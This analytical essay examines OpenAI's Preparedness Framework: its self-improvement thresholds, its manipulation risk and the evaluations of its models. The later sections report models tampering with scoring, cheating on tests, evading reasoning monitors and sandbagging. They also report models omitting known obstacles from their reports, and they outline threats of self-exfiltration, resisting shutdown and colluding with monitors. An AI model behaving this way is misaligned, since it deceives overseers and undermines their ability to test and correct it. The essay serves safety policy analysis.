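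At $1,000 a victim, a fraud would need a million victims to reach the new financial threshold, instead of 200 million. But the single-incident condition makes the threshold harder to meet, because manipulation often spreads its harm across many separate conversations, and it is unclear when these count as one incident.

The figures may not be a minimum, however. OpenAI defines systemic risk as "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", *including* those that reach 50 deaths or $1 billion, and it lists election interference without requiring any deaths. On a natural reading, serious damage to a democratic process can be severe harm in itself, whereas under version 2 it would count only if it led to mass casualties or enormous economic losses.

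OpenAI has done much less with manipulation than with the document's other three risks. It describes three tiers of capability, with examples, for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over AI. It provides no tier for manipulation, though it writes that "this risk tier" may change substantially. The whole manipulation section is one short paragraph, in which OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and favours monitoring after release.

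Novelty can't fully explain the gap. OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, but it still wrote three of them. Google DeepMind also set a level for manipulation, though it described the research as nascent.

A likelier explanation is that OpenAI based the tiers on version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which had no threshold for manipulation. OpenAI (2026) announced the new document on 28 May and said that the Framework "remains the foundation" for its approach to the most serious risks, and that the document applies the relevant parts of it to legal obligations. The second biological and chemical tier, for instance, repeats version 2's High threshold almost word for word, including the comparison with the tools of 2021. OpenAI could have reused the Beta's four levels of persuasion, but it had abandoned them.

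The missing tiers matter because OpenAI uses tiers to decide whether it may release a model. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff estimate how much risk remains after safeguards, review the tiers and add a safety margin. If the risk is too high, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further protections. The company could in theory hold back a manipulative model under this general rule, but it hasn't said what result would lead it to do so.

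This is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which lists harmful manipulation among the areas where the document "covers risk assessment and mitigation". OpenAI does mitigate the risk by closing accounts and publishing reports, but says it is still in "the early stages" of working out how to assess that risk.

Even without a perfect test, OpenAI could start with a provisional tier for models that beat professional persuaders in ordinary conversation and a higher tier for models that get people to act against their own interests. If a model reached the first tier, OpenAI might have to run human studies before releasing its weights, since monitoring can't help after that. The evidence that persuasive effects fade would be a good reason to keep the safeguards at that tier light.

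OpenAI could add something like this when it reviews the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it has committed to do at least once every 12 months, taking account of new model capabilities and industry practice. If OpenAI finds that it isn't adhering to the EU Code, it has to draw up a plan to fix that.

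## Why did AI self-improvement get its own category, and what do its thresholds mean?

In the Beta, AI self-improvement was one of several abilities that OpenAI graded together as "model autonomy". OpenAI introduced model autonomy mainly as a misuse problem, since an autonomous model would let someone run a large harmful operation that adapts when others try to shut it down. It also called autonomy a prerequisite for self-improvement, acquiring resources and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of the company's control.

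| Level in the Beta | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions on explicit instruction |
| Medium | Chain actions together and acquire resources, for instance by renting a server or finishing a freelance job, or complete well-specified coding tasks in a small practice project |
| High | Carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a real company codebase that amount to a significant step towards self-improvement |
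| Critical | Survive and copy itself in the outside world with minimal instruction, or exfiltrate itself past current security, or conduct AI research fully autonomously |

OpenAI's example of the High level was a code change that trains a new model to be better at editing code. OpenAI expected such a model to speed up AI research immediately. But the model might not be able to sustain the improvements, and a shortage of computing power would still limit it.

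At the Critical level, a model might on its own find and confirm a way to train AI with half the computing power. OpenAI thought this could set off an "intelligence explosion", a cycle in which each improvement makes the system better at producing the next one. The gains might then come too fast for people to anticipate or respond to.

A single grade for all these abilities didn't show which ones a model had. A model that excelled at AI research but couldn't keep itself running for a day outside OpenAI's servers would have been rated Critical, and so would a self-copying program with no research ability.

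### Why OpenAI separated it

In version 2, OpenAI describes self-improvement as a distinct risk, "a hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". It says it uses different tests for self-improvement than for the other two parts of model autonomy. It considers the threat models for those two parts too immature for the tracked list.

The sample scorecard in the Beta used a different kind of test for each ability. OpenAI proposed testing research ability by checking whether a model could find savings in computing power or fix bugs that had made another model worse. For resource acquisition, it proposed checking whether the model could buy server space or complete jobs on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelancers. A third kind of test covered breaking through the protections around the model's own weights. A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence of ability on the others, so separate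 grades are more informative. Even Mowshowitz, who strongly objected to moving the other two parts to the second tier, agreed that they were distinct threats.

### The two thresholds

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline | The model can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development |
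| How OpenAI would recognise it | No separate indicator | Either a superhuman research-scientist agent (the "leading indicator") or a generation of model improvement in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months (the "lagging indicator") |
| Why it matters | Self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, so OpenAI should already have made significant progress on the safety and security work it will need at Critical | New capabilities and risks may appear faster than OpenAI's oversight can deal with them, including risks to human control of the system |
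| What OpenAI must do | Apply security controls that meet its High standard | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

A research engineer builds and debugs the software that researchers need for their experiments. A model reaches High if it gives researchers about as much help in total as a good engineer would, even if it can't do the engineer's whole job by itself. Mowshowitz points out that this takes much less capability than doing the whole job.

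He also finds it odd that OpenAI didn't express the threshold as a percentage, and guesses that one strong assistant per researcher would speed up work by 50% or 100%. A percentage would be clearer, but OpenAI would still have to say what it applied to, since the current wording could mean a speedup in coding or in the whole project. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, half of it spent writing code and half waiting for experiments to run. An assistant that makes coding 100% faster saves two and a half weeks, which makes the whole project only a third faster.

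Whether a model meets the threshold also depends on how much OpenAI's staff use it. A capable model has little impact if researchers don't trust it, and OpenAI can't observe its full impact until they have worked with it for a while. OpenAI can estimate the impact in advance with coding and research tests, but it then has to judge what score corresponds to the impact of one mid-career engineer.

Mowshowitz objects that the 2024 baseline leaves out the help researchers already had from AI by then. He asks whether OpenAI is ready to admit that the early stages of self-improvement had already begun, and that it was fine with this until the process got much faster. One practical reason to use 2024 is that staff can still remember how they worked then and OpenAI has records of how long its projects took. But when a model reaches the threshold, the total speed-up from AI will be larger than the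 speed-up measured from 2024.

Critics disagree about whether the High threshold is too high. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, his review of the Beta, Mowshowitz had already called the High level for autonomy too high. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view of the new High threshold and finds nothing frightening, in this category, about models below it. That view is more convincing if High is a warning, because people still choose the research and check the results at that stage. It would be less reassuring if a model could go from High to Critical within a few months.

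The Critical threshold is harder to reach than it was in the Beta, which required only full autonomy in AI research and gave the example of a single discovery that doubled efficiency. The leading indicator now requires a "superhuman" agent. This leaves a gap in OpenAI's definition, because a system could automate all the company's research while being only as good as its human staff. Thousands of copies working day and night might still make progress very quickly. Such a system would fit the phrase "fully automated AI R&D", but OpenAI might not classify it as Critical until the acceleration met the lagging indicator.

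### How late is the lagging indicator?

OpenAI gives the improvement from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. That pace means taking one-fifth of the time needed in 2024, so the example implies that such a step took 20 weeks then. OpenAI doesn't define "several months", but at four weeks per step, the number of steps is easy to work out for any length of time.

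| How long the faster pace lasts | Complete four-week steps | Time for the same progress at the 2024 pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (13 weeks) | 3 | 60 weeks |
| 4 months (17 weeks) | 4 | 80 weeks |
| 6 months (26 weeks) | 6 | 120 weeks |

OpenAI could therefore go through three to six generations before it could confirm from the indicator that the first had been a warning. With six, it would have made more than two years' worth of progress in half a year.

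These figures assume a constant pace, but recursive improvement means each model helps build the next one faster. If the first step took four weeks and every later step took a quarter less time than the last, OpenAI would complete five generations in just over 12 weeks. Mowshowitz makes the same adjustment and raises his estimate from three generations to at least four. He thinks the phrase "way too late" has "never been more applicable", since the models at the end of this period would be far more capable than the one that started it.

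He also reports that someone answered this objection by telling him the lagging indicator is only a "secondary backstop". On that reading, OpenAI expects to recognise a superhuman research agent first and to act then. The backstop would matter if the tests missed such an agent, or if the acceleration came from many systems working together, none of which was superhuman by itself.

OpenAI's other rules allow it to act earlier. It says it will start work on safeguards when a system "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and that models it forecasts will reach Critical also need extra protection. It can test versions of a model that is still in training. The framework also covers important agents that only OpenAI's own staff use, which is essential here because a model could speed up AI research for months without OpenAI ever releasing it.

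But acting early requires good forecasts, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI for hardly mentioning them in version 2, after promising in the Beta to forecast risks. It also recommends that OpenAI add a safety buffer by assuming a model can do somewhat more than its test results show. OpenAI itself says that any one-time test gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. A buffer would be particularly useful for self-improvement, where a small underestimate could mean OpenAI responds a whole model generation too late.

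Even a fast series of new models might not meet the indicator, because the model has to be "causing" the improvement. AI development can accelerate when a company buys more chips or when old research projects produce results. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed the company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). He may well be right, but these causes are hard to separate when models help staff write software, plan experiments and use the new chips efficiently. OpenAI could reduce the problem by starting a review after the first unusually fast generation, whatever the cause, and using the review to work out how much the model contributed.

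### Why does High trigger so little?

The three Tracked Categories have different requirements at High, and self-improvement has the fewest.

| Requirement at High | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards against misuse before external release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | No | Yes | No |

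Security controls protect a model against theft and tampering. They include strict limits on which employees can access it, separate networks, encryption and outside audits. They make sense for self-improvement because a thief could use the model to speed up a rival's research. They also take time to build, which is a good reason to require them before a model reaches the Critical threshold.

Safeguards against misalignment address a different danger, which is that the model itself might take harmful actions its developers didn't intend. They include software that monitors an AI agent's actions, human approval for risky steps, and limits on the agent's internet access. OpenAI requires them for cybersecurity partly because, if a model could get past its sandbox or monitors, the company might be unable to track any other risk.

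That reasoning applies to self-improvement too. A model that gives every researcher the equivalent of an engineer will write some of the code that trains, tests and monitors later models. If it were misaligned, it could hide a flaw in that code without hacking anything, because the researchers would have given it access. OpenAI recognises this danger elsewhere in version 2, where it mentions models that embed vulnerabilities in safeguards code.

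*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* tentatively favors having internal use of a High self-improvement model trigger misalignment safeguards. Mowshowitz is more forceful and can't see why a model at this level should be exempt from them. He also notes that OpenAI would allow public API access to such a model once the security controls were in place. He adds that a company with anything close to a superhuman researcher would keep it from competitors for ordinary business reasons, though those reasons wouldn't stop the company from using it internally.

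The gap may be smaller in practice. OpenAI has a general rule that any High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before release. A model that works like a very good research engineer is also likely to be good at finding flaws in software, so it might reach High in cybersecurity and trigger the stricter requirements anyway. However, the general rule is vague, as noted in the LessWrong analysis, because "sufficiently" could describe the right amount of protection at any level of danger. Relying on the cybersecurity rating also makes the protection depend on a test of a different skill.

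OpenAI had gone further by August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards a model for good results) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors look for signs of trouble inside the model as it works and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert and staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

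This is the kind of protection the critics wanted, and it is a substantial burden. But OpenAI introduced it after the Hugging Face breach and its own findings about Astra's hacking ability, and the High threshold for self-improvement still doesn't require it.

The security controls also have to be good, since they are all that High specifically requires in this category. The LessWrong analysis finds them impossible to evaluate because OpenAI mostly lists principles, such as giving staff only the access they need. It would prefer OpenAI to publish the results of simulated attacks and say which attackers it expects to withstand. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI should already have most of these controls. If it does, a finding of High would change very little.

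### What would OpenAI halt at Critical?

The Critical requirement sounds much stricter, but its effect depends on what "halt further development" means. OpenAI uses the same phrase for cybersecurity, and Astra showed how the company might apply the rule.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. It paused internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions. By OpenAI's 18 August update, some training and testing met the requirements, but a significant number of other tasks were still on hold. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September and prepared stronger safeguards for its release.

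OpenAI therefore paused part of the work and resumed it in stages as protections were ready. This is reasonable for a model that might attack other computers, because staff can isolate each task from the internet. It would be less reassuring for self-improvement, where the danger comes from the research itself, because even a perfectly isolated model could still design a successor that nobody understands.

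The wording also leaves unclear whether OpenAI, having stopped developing a Critical model, could still use it to develop others. A narrow reading would allow this. A more sensible reading would require OpenAI to stop developing the model's successors as well, because it would presumably forecast that they would be Critical too. Stating this explicitly would be safer, since a company whose model has just become a superhuman researcher will have a strong incentive to choose the narrow reading.

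According to the LessWrong analysis, OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities when it published version 2. Mowshowitz knows of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate, and argues that any pause has to come before a model reaches Critical. OpenAI could reply that it can't design precise safeguards for a system that doesn't exist, and that committing to stop until it has them is the cautious choice. This approach works only if OpenAI notices the threshold in time and the "specified" safeguards are also effective. A separate OpenAI rule does require that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

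In August 2026 OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and planned to bring its safeguards together "across training and deployment". A rule about what a Critical model may do inside the company would fit that plan.

### Does self-improvement meet OpenAI's own criteria?

OpenAI calls the risk from AI self-improvement "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable". It also says the consequences could be severely harmful, but doesn't call the risk measurable. Severity and measurability are the two criteria that self-improvement least clearly meets.

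The category meets OpenAI's requirement that a risk be plausible. AI could speed up research until new capabilities arrive faster than staff can test them, and people could eventually lose control of a system they don't understand. The first part of this pathway looks more likely now than in 2025. Pachocki strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement, according to Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. He knows the company's research better than outsiders do, but a prediction of faster research isn't evidence that people will lose control.

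Self-improvement is also net new, at least at the Critical level, because nobody could automate AI research with the tools of 2021. The High level is less clearly new. OpenAI could have hired a human assistant for every researcher, so the main difference is cost.

Losing control of an AI system might be impossible to reverse, which would meet the last criterion. But before that point, OpenAI could remedy the problem by stopping its own training runs. The risk is irremediable only if the company notices too late, so this part of its case depends on the acceleration being "hard-to-track".

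But that makes it harder to call the risk measurable. OpenAI claims to have "mature evaluations" for all its Tracked Categories, including this one, which it can hardly track. These can both be true if the evaluations measure individual skills and the difficulty is in measuring their combined effect. OpenAI can test whether a model fixes a bug in training software, but it is much harder to tell how much thousands of such fixes speed up the whole company. Tests of individual skills therefore track the potential for severe harm only loosely, while the criterion requires a close match. Kumari also reports that OpenAI thinks it is becoming harder to determine exactly how capable a model is, because a model may beat people at some tasks and be difficult to evaluate on others.

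OpenAI asserts that the harm from self-improvement could be severe but doesn't support this in any detail. It gives no estimate of deaths or losses, although it gives one for biological weapons at the Critical threshold.

As with persuasion, the harm from AI self-improvement would be indirect. If faster research produces a model that can help make a pathogen, OpenAI already has a category for that danger. A separate category for self-improvement is useful because tests in the other categories might not keep up with new models. If a laboratory study of a model's biological skills takes 12 weeks and a new generation arrives every four weeks, the model in the study will be three generations out of date when the results are ready.

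This argument is strong enough to justify tracking self-improvement despite some weakness in the measurements, but it isn't one of the five criteria. OpenAI says some Research Categories "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could undermine the safeguards for other risks as they advance. Self-improvement fits that description quite well, so a strict reading of the rules might have put it in that second tier.

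OpenAI has therefore applied its criteria for tracking more leniently to self-improvement than to other risks. It could justify this by adding a rule that a capability also qualifies if it would make the other categories unreliable. But it would then have to explain why sandbagging, which can make any safety test unreliable, is still only a Research Category.

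## Has any OpenAI model come near the self-improvement thresholds?

One released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and none has reached Critical. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a review that quotes the system card, reports that OpenAI gave Astra the High rating in November 2026 and that it was the company's first externally deployed model to meet that threshold. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports the same rating.

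| Date | Model | OpenAI's determination |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Below High |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | No "plausible chance" of reaching High |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | No "plausible chance" of reaching High |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Below High |
| August 2026 | Updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | Below High |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Below High |
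| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Below High |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Below High |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High |

The entries for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 use wording from the GPT-5.1 card that OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, reproduces on its website. OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High in its preview card, before the general release, and did the same for the newer versions of Sol and Luna in its August update.

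OpenAI therefore went from seeing no plausible chance of a model reaching High to finding that one had in about a year. Its claim that this model was the first covers every earlier release, including GPT-6.1 Sol, but a model that only OpenAI's staff used may have reached the threshold sooner.

### The tests of 2025

OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini, the first models it released under version 2, mainly on the work of a software or research engineer. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) includes these results:

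| Test | What the model has to do | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding interview | Solve 18 problems like those in OpenAI's job interviews | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| OpenAI PRs | Reproduce changes that employees made to OpenAI's code | 44% | 39% |
| PaperBench | Replicate 20 AI research papers from scratch | 18% | 24% |

"PR" stands for pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase. The model gets the code as it was before an employee's change, along with a description of what the change should do. It succeeds if its own version passes hidden checks.

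Models already scored too close to the maximum on the coding interview for it to be useful in comparing them. OpenAI gave these scores little weight because an interview question takes about an hour, while a real research project takes between a month and more than a year. On PaperBench, which breaks the replications into 8,316 separately graded tasks, o3 did worse than the older o1. In another test, o3 completed freelance software jobs worth $86,100 out of a possible $453,800, or 19%.

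OpenAI concluded that the models were competent at well-specified coding tasks but did poorly on open-ended ones, and that they seemed to lack the capabilities required for High. Their scores were low enough that the exact position of the threshold hardly mattered.

### The tests since July 2026

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI needed harder tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card (2026) explains that one of the existing tests, Monorepo-Bench, was becoming saturated, and that another, OPQA, contained problems that nobody could have solved under the test conditions. OpenAI replaced them with a set of five:

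- Research debugging uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix.
- KernelGen 1P asks the model to write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware.
- NanoGPT asks it to speed up the training of a small language model on a single H100 chip.
- PostTrainBench Lite gives it five hours to improve a raw open model on a particular benchmark.
- MLE-Bench Revised contains 72 machine-learning competition problems. It keeps the most informative tasks from the MLE-bench that OpenAI published in 2024 and replaces the others with newer ones.

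The NanoGPT score is the share of the original training time that a solution saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it trains the language model in about 28% of the original time, or 3.6 times as fast. Near the top of the scale, small gains in score are large gains in speed. A score of 80% would mean training five times as fast, and 90% would mean ten times.

None of the five tests appears in the o3 card, so OpenAI's progress towards High from April 2025 to September 2026 cannot be plotted on one scale. The new tests are more realistic, but models may soon saturate them too. OpenAI says MLE-Bench Revised is closer to saturation than the original, but more informative.

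OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives one result that bears directly on the rating. Astra scored 78.05% on research debugging, below what OpenAI calls its "indicative threshold" for High. The text doesn't state the threshold, though it gives exact figures for the biological tests and explains where most of them come from. (An appendix describes the same result as below the *Critical* threshold, which is probably a slip.)

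The score corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs, so the threshold must be between 33 and 41. Researchers had already solved all of these bugs, so it is reasonable to expect a very high score from a model that is supposed to be as useful as a good engineer. But a model that reaches High will have little room left to improve on this test, so OpenAI will need another way to measure further progress.

### Did OpenAI already have a "research intern"?

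Three days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern. According to The Information, Pachocki had predicted this in a 2025 livestream, along with a system capable of more advanced research by March 2028. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company also writes that it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

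The intern still needs a lot of supervision. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out cases with an uncertain outcome, so this figure is approximate.

The claim is compatible with a rating below High, as the terms are defined. The intern needs well-defined tasks, while High requires a model to help every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. An intern who can finish a three-day project with some guidance may still be much less useful than an experienced colleague.

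OpenAI's data on how its researchers work make the answer less reassuring. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by the research staff, up from less than one before June. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. A mid-career research engineer gives colleagues this kind of help, so agents had already taken over part of that job.

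The Decoder describes a larger example in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. A researcher gave Sol a loosely worded request, and Sol found the settings, chose the chips and ran the later stages of Luna's training. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, clarified that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own training and Sol had only adapted them. He still thought the work would have taken two researchers perhaps another two weeks. By that estimate, Sol, which OpenAI rated below High, saved about four weeks of skilled labour on one task.

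One good reason not to conclude that the rating was wrong is that not all hours of agent work are useful. An agent that spends eight hours on an approach that fails still adds a full workday to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes this point about the 3.1 figure, which shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many people they could replace.

Some researchers also got far more help than others. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the median was more than $600. The High threshold is about what *every* researcher gets, and a few people running dozens of agents can raise the average without bringing anyone else closer to having a full-time engineer.

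OpenAI doesn't explain how the two statements fit together. In the September post, it mentions the Preparedness Framework only in connection with Astra's hacking ability. The closest it comes to an explanation is a comment in the Astra card that models still solve only some of the difficult debugging tasks.

The bigger problem is that the threshold concerns how much a model helps researchers, while the card reports how well the model does research tasks alone and the September post reports how much researchers use it. OpenAI could test this more directly by giving its staff comparable projects, randomly assigning some of them to use current agents and the rest to use 2024 tools, and comparing how long the projects take. It would lose some research time but learn much more about whether a model had reached High.

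### What outside testers found

METR tested o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and both models' cheating complicated the results. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. o3's was about an hour and a half. But when METR asked o3 to make a piece of code run faster, the model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for instance by changing how the test measured time. METR counted such attempts as failures.

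By GPT-5.6 Sol, the problem had become serious enough that METR no longer considered the time horizon a robust measure of the model's ability. According to the GPT-5.6 card, METR detected an unusually high rate of cheating, and the result depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. OpenAI suggested that it had trained the model to be more persistent, which could lead the model to keep pursuing a goal in ways the test didn't allow.

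METR turned to other test results and to incident reports from OpenAI, and judged that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. That judgment supports a rating below *Critical*, but it doesn't settle whether Sol was below *High*, since a model can help every researcher a great deal without replacing any.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a narrower research skill by asking models to rebuild biological AI systems from published papers. A version of GPT-6 Astra that rarely refuses requests reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. This is a clear improvement in replicating AI research, but six tasks in one field are not enough to determine how much faster a whole laboratory works.

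### What changed when a model reached High

GPT-6.2 Astra crossed the High threshold less than three months after OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra below it. Coding ability alone doesn't seem to explain the result. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost, yet OpenAI rated Sol below High. Astra may be better at planning experiments or working out why one has failed, but the different ratings may also reflect a small difference near the cut-off.

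A company that can run five copies of Sol for the cost of one Astra might get more help from Sol, even though each copy is less capable. OpenAI rates models one at a time, so it could miss an acceleration driven mainly by large numbers of cheap models.

In response to the High rating, OpenAI increased its monitoring and checked the model for misalignment, in addition to applying the security controls that version 2 specifically requires at that level. InfoCity attributes the broader monitoring and stricter filters to the self-improvement rating. But OpenAI also rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity, which calls for strong safeguards anyway, so it is hard to know how much the self-improvement rating added.

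Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting the model had reached High. He says the precautions are "not nothing" but doubts they would be enough when it mattered most. Some of the card's other findings support his doubts. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better than the older model at evading software that monitors its reasoning. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

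That last habit is especially troublesome in research. If an agent runs an experiment, notices that some of the data are corrupt and reports the result without saying so, a researcher may spend weeks building on a false finding. The model would then have slowed research progress even though it increased the number of experiments.

The ratings are also less certain when a model recognises tests, because a low score is good evidence of low ability only if the model was trying to do well. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to do badly on a test, could do so without detection. There is no sign that it did this on the self-improvement tests.

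### How far away is Critical?

On the available evidence, released models are well short of the fully automated research that Critical requires. In its September post, OpenAI says people still set research priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or release a system. High-level planning made up very little of what its agents wrote. Even the automated researcher OpenAI hopes to build by March 2028 would work under human supervision.

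The other route to Critical, the lagging indicator, requires a new generation about every four weeks for several months. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, and GPT-6.2 at least eight weeks after that. Even if each counts as a full generation, this was about half the required pace. Release dates are only a rough measure, though, because OpenAI can hold back a finished model, and it paused some of its training during this period.

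If a halt at Critical covered only the model that reached that self-improvement threshold, much of the research might continue on the next best one. According to the September post, the computing power used for Astra-class training fell by 59.2% in a week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra on 7 August, but growth in training of other models made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI says this is consistent with researchers switching to models that the restrictions didn't cover.

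### Could perplexity measure the acceleration?

Pachocki proposed a different yardstick on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't been trained on, and a lower score is better. OpenAI reports its logarithm, measured on the company's own code:

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token |
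|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The last column assumes natural logarithms and uses the geometric mean, the average that perplexity is based on. The differences look small, but Pachocki argues that new abilities have repeatedly appeared as the score fell, and that no one could predict which ones.

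Perplexity is useful for tracking self-improvement because it measures progress whether people or machines produced it. Pachocki also describes a danger that the Critical threshold could miss. He thinks AI might cause a sudden jump by making discoveries in pretraining algorithms alone (pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text). He points to mathematics, where OpenAI's models went quickly from failing at open problems to solving one after another, and says something similar could conceivably happen in pretraining as soon as 2027. People could still be running every other part of the process, so OpenAI wouldn't have "fully automated" AI research.

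The comparison with mathematics is suggestive but imperfect, because a mathematician can check a proof without running anything, while a new training method has to work when run on expensive chips. Pachocki acknowledges that his field relies more on experiments. He credits automation with only a smaller part of the acceleration in 2026, though he says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models.

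Perplexity would be a poor substitute for the lagging indicator, because it mostly misses improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored similarly despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and from models that reason before answering. These methods also produced the step from o1 to o3, OpenAI's own example of a generation. If perplexity barely changed in 2024, almost any improvement in pretraining now would look more than five times as fast.

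Scores also depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens. Microsoft's AI chief says different laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible. These problems matter less if OpenAI uses the score only to compare its own models on the same data.

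Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better. He didn't set a first limit or a date. On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in a proposal for industry-wide limits that developers could raise as safety techniques improve. People Matters reports that they want the first threshold to prioritise how well people can monitor a model. That would be a demanding first threshold, because OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra, the first released model at High for self-improvement, is even better at evading some of the monitors.

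## What does a Research Category commit OpenAI to?

Under version 2, a model's ability to evade its monitors belongs to a Research Category, not to the rating for AI self-improvement. OpenAI says it puts a capability in this second tier either because measuring it rigorously requires more research, or because it causes no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against the tracked risks.

| Research Category | What the model could do | Ground | "Potential response" |
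|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions that amounts to a High-level threat such as a cyberattack | Hard to measure, and could weaken safeguards | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require a safeguards report on misalignment |
| Sandbagging | Perform very differently in safety tests than in real use | Weakens safeguards | Find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume a cautiously high score |
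| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm | Hard to measure | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers, collude with the models that monitor it, or plant flaws in safety code | Weakens safeguards | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require safeguards that hold up against this behaviour |
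| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone create a radiological threat, or get closer to a nuclear one without detection | Hard to measure | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

OpenAI doesn't assign a ground to each area, so the third column is an inference from its descriptions.

For sandbagging and undermining safeguards, OpenAI is interested in a model's "propensity" (how likely it is to behave this way) as well as its ability. Propensity is hard to test because the behaviour may be rare. If a model sabotages safety code once in every 10,000 tasks, a test of 500 tasks would have only about a 5% chance of catching it, but the model would do it about 100 times over a million tasks.

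### What OpenAI promises

For all five areas, OpenAI promises to work with outside experts to develop threat models, improve measurement methods, and share summaries of its findings with the public "where feasible". It also promises to review the latest research on each area "periodically". The SAG receives the results and considers whether they justify changing OpenAI's practices or the framework itself.

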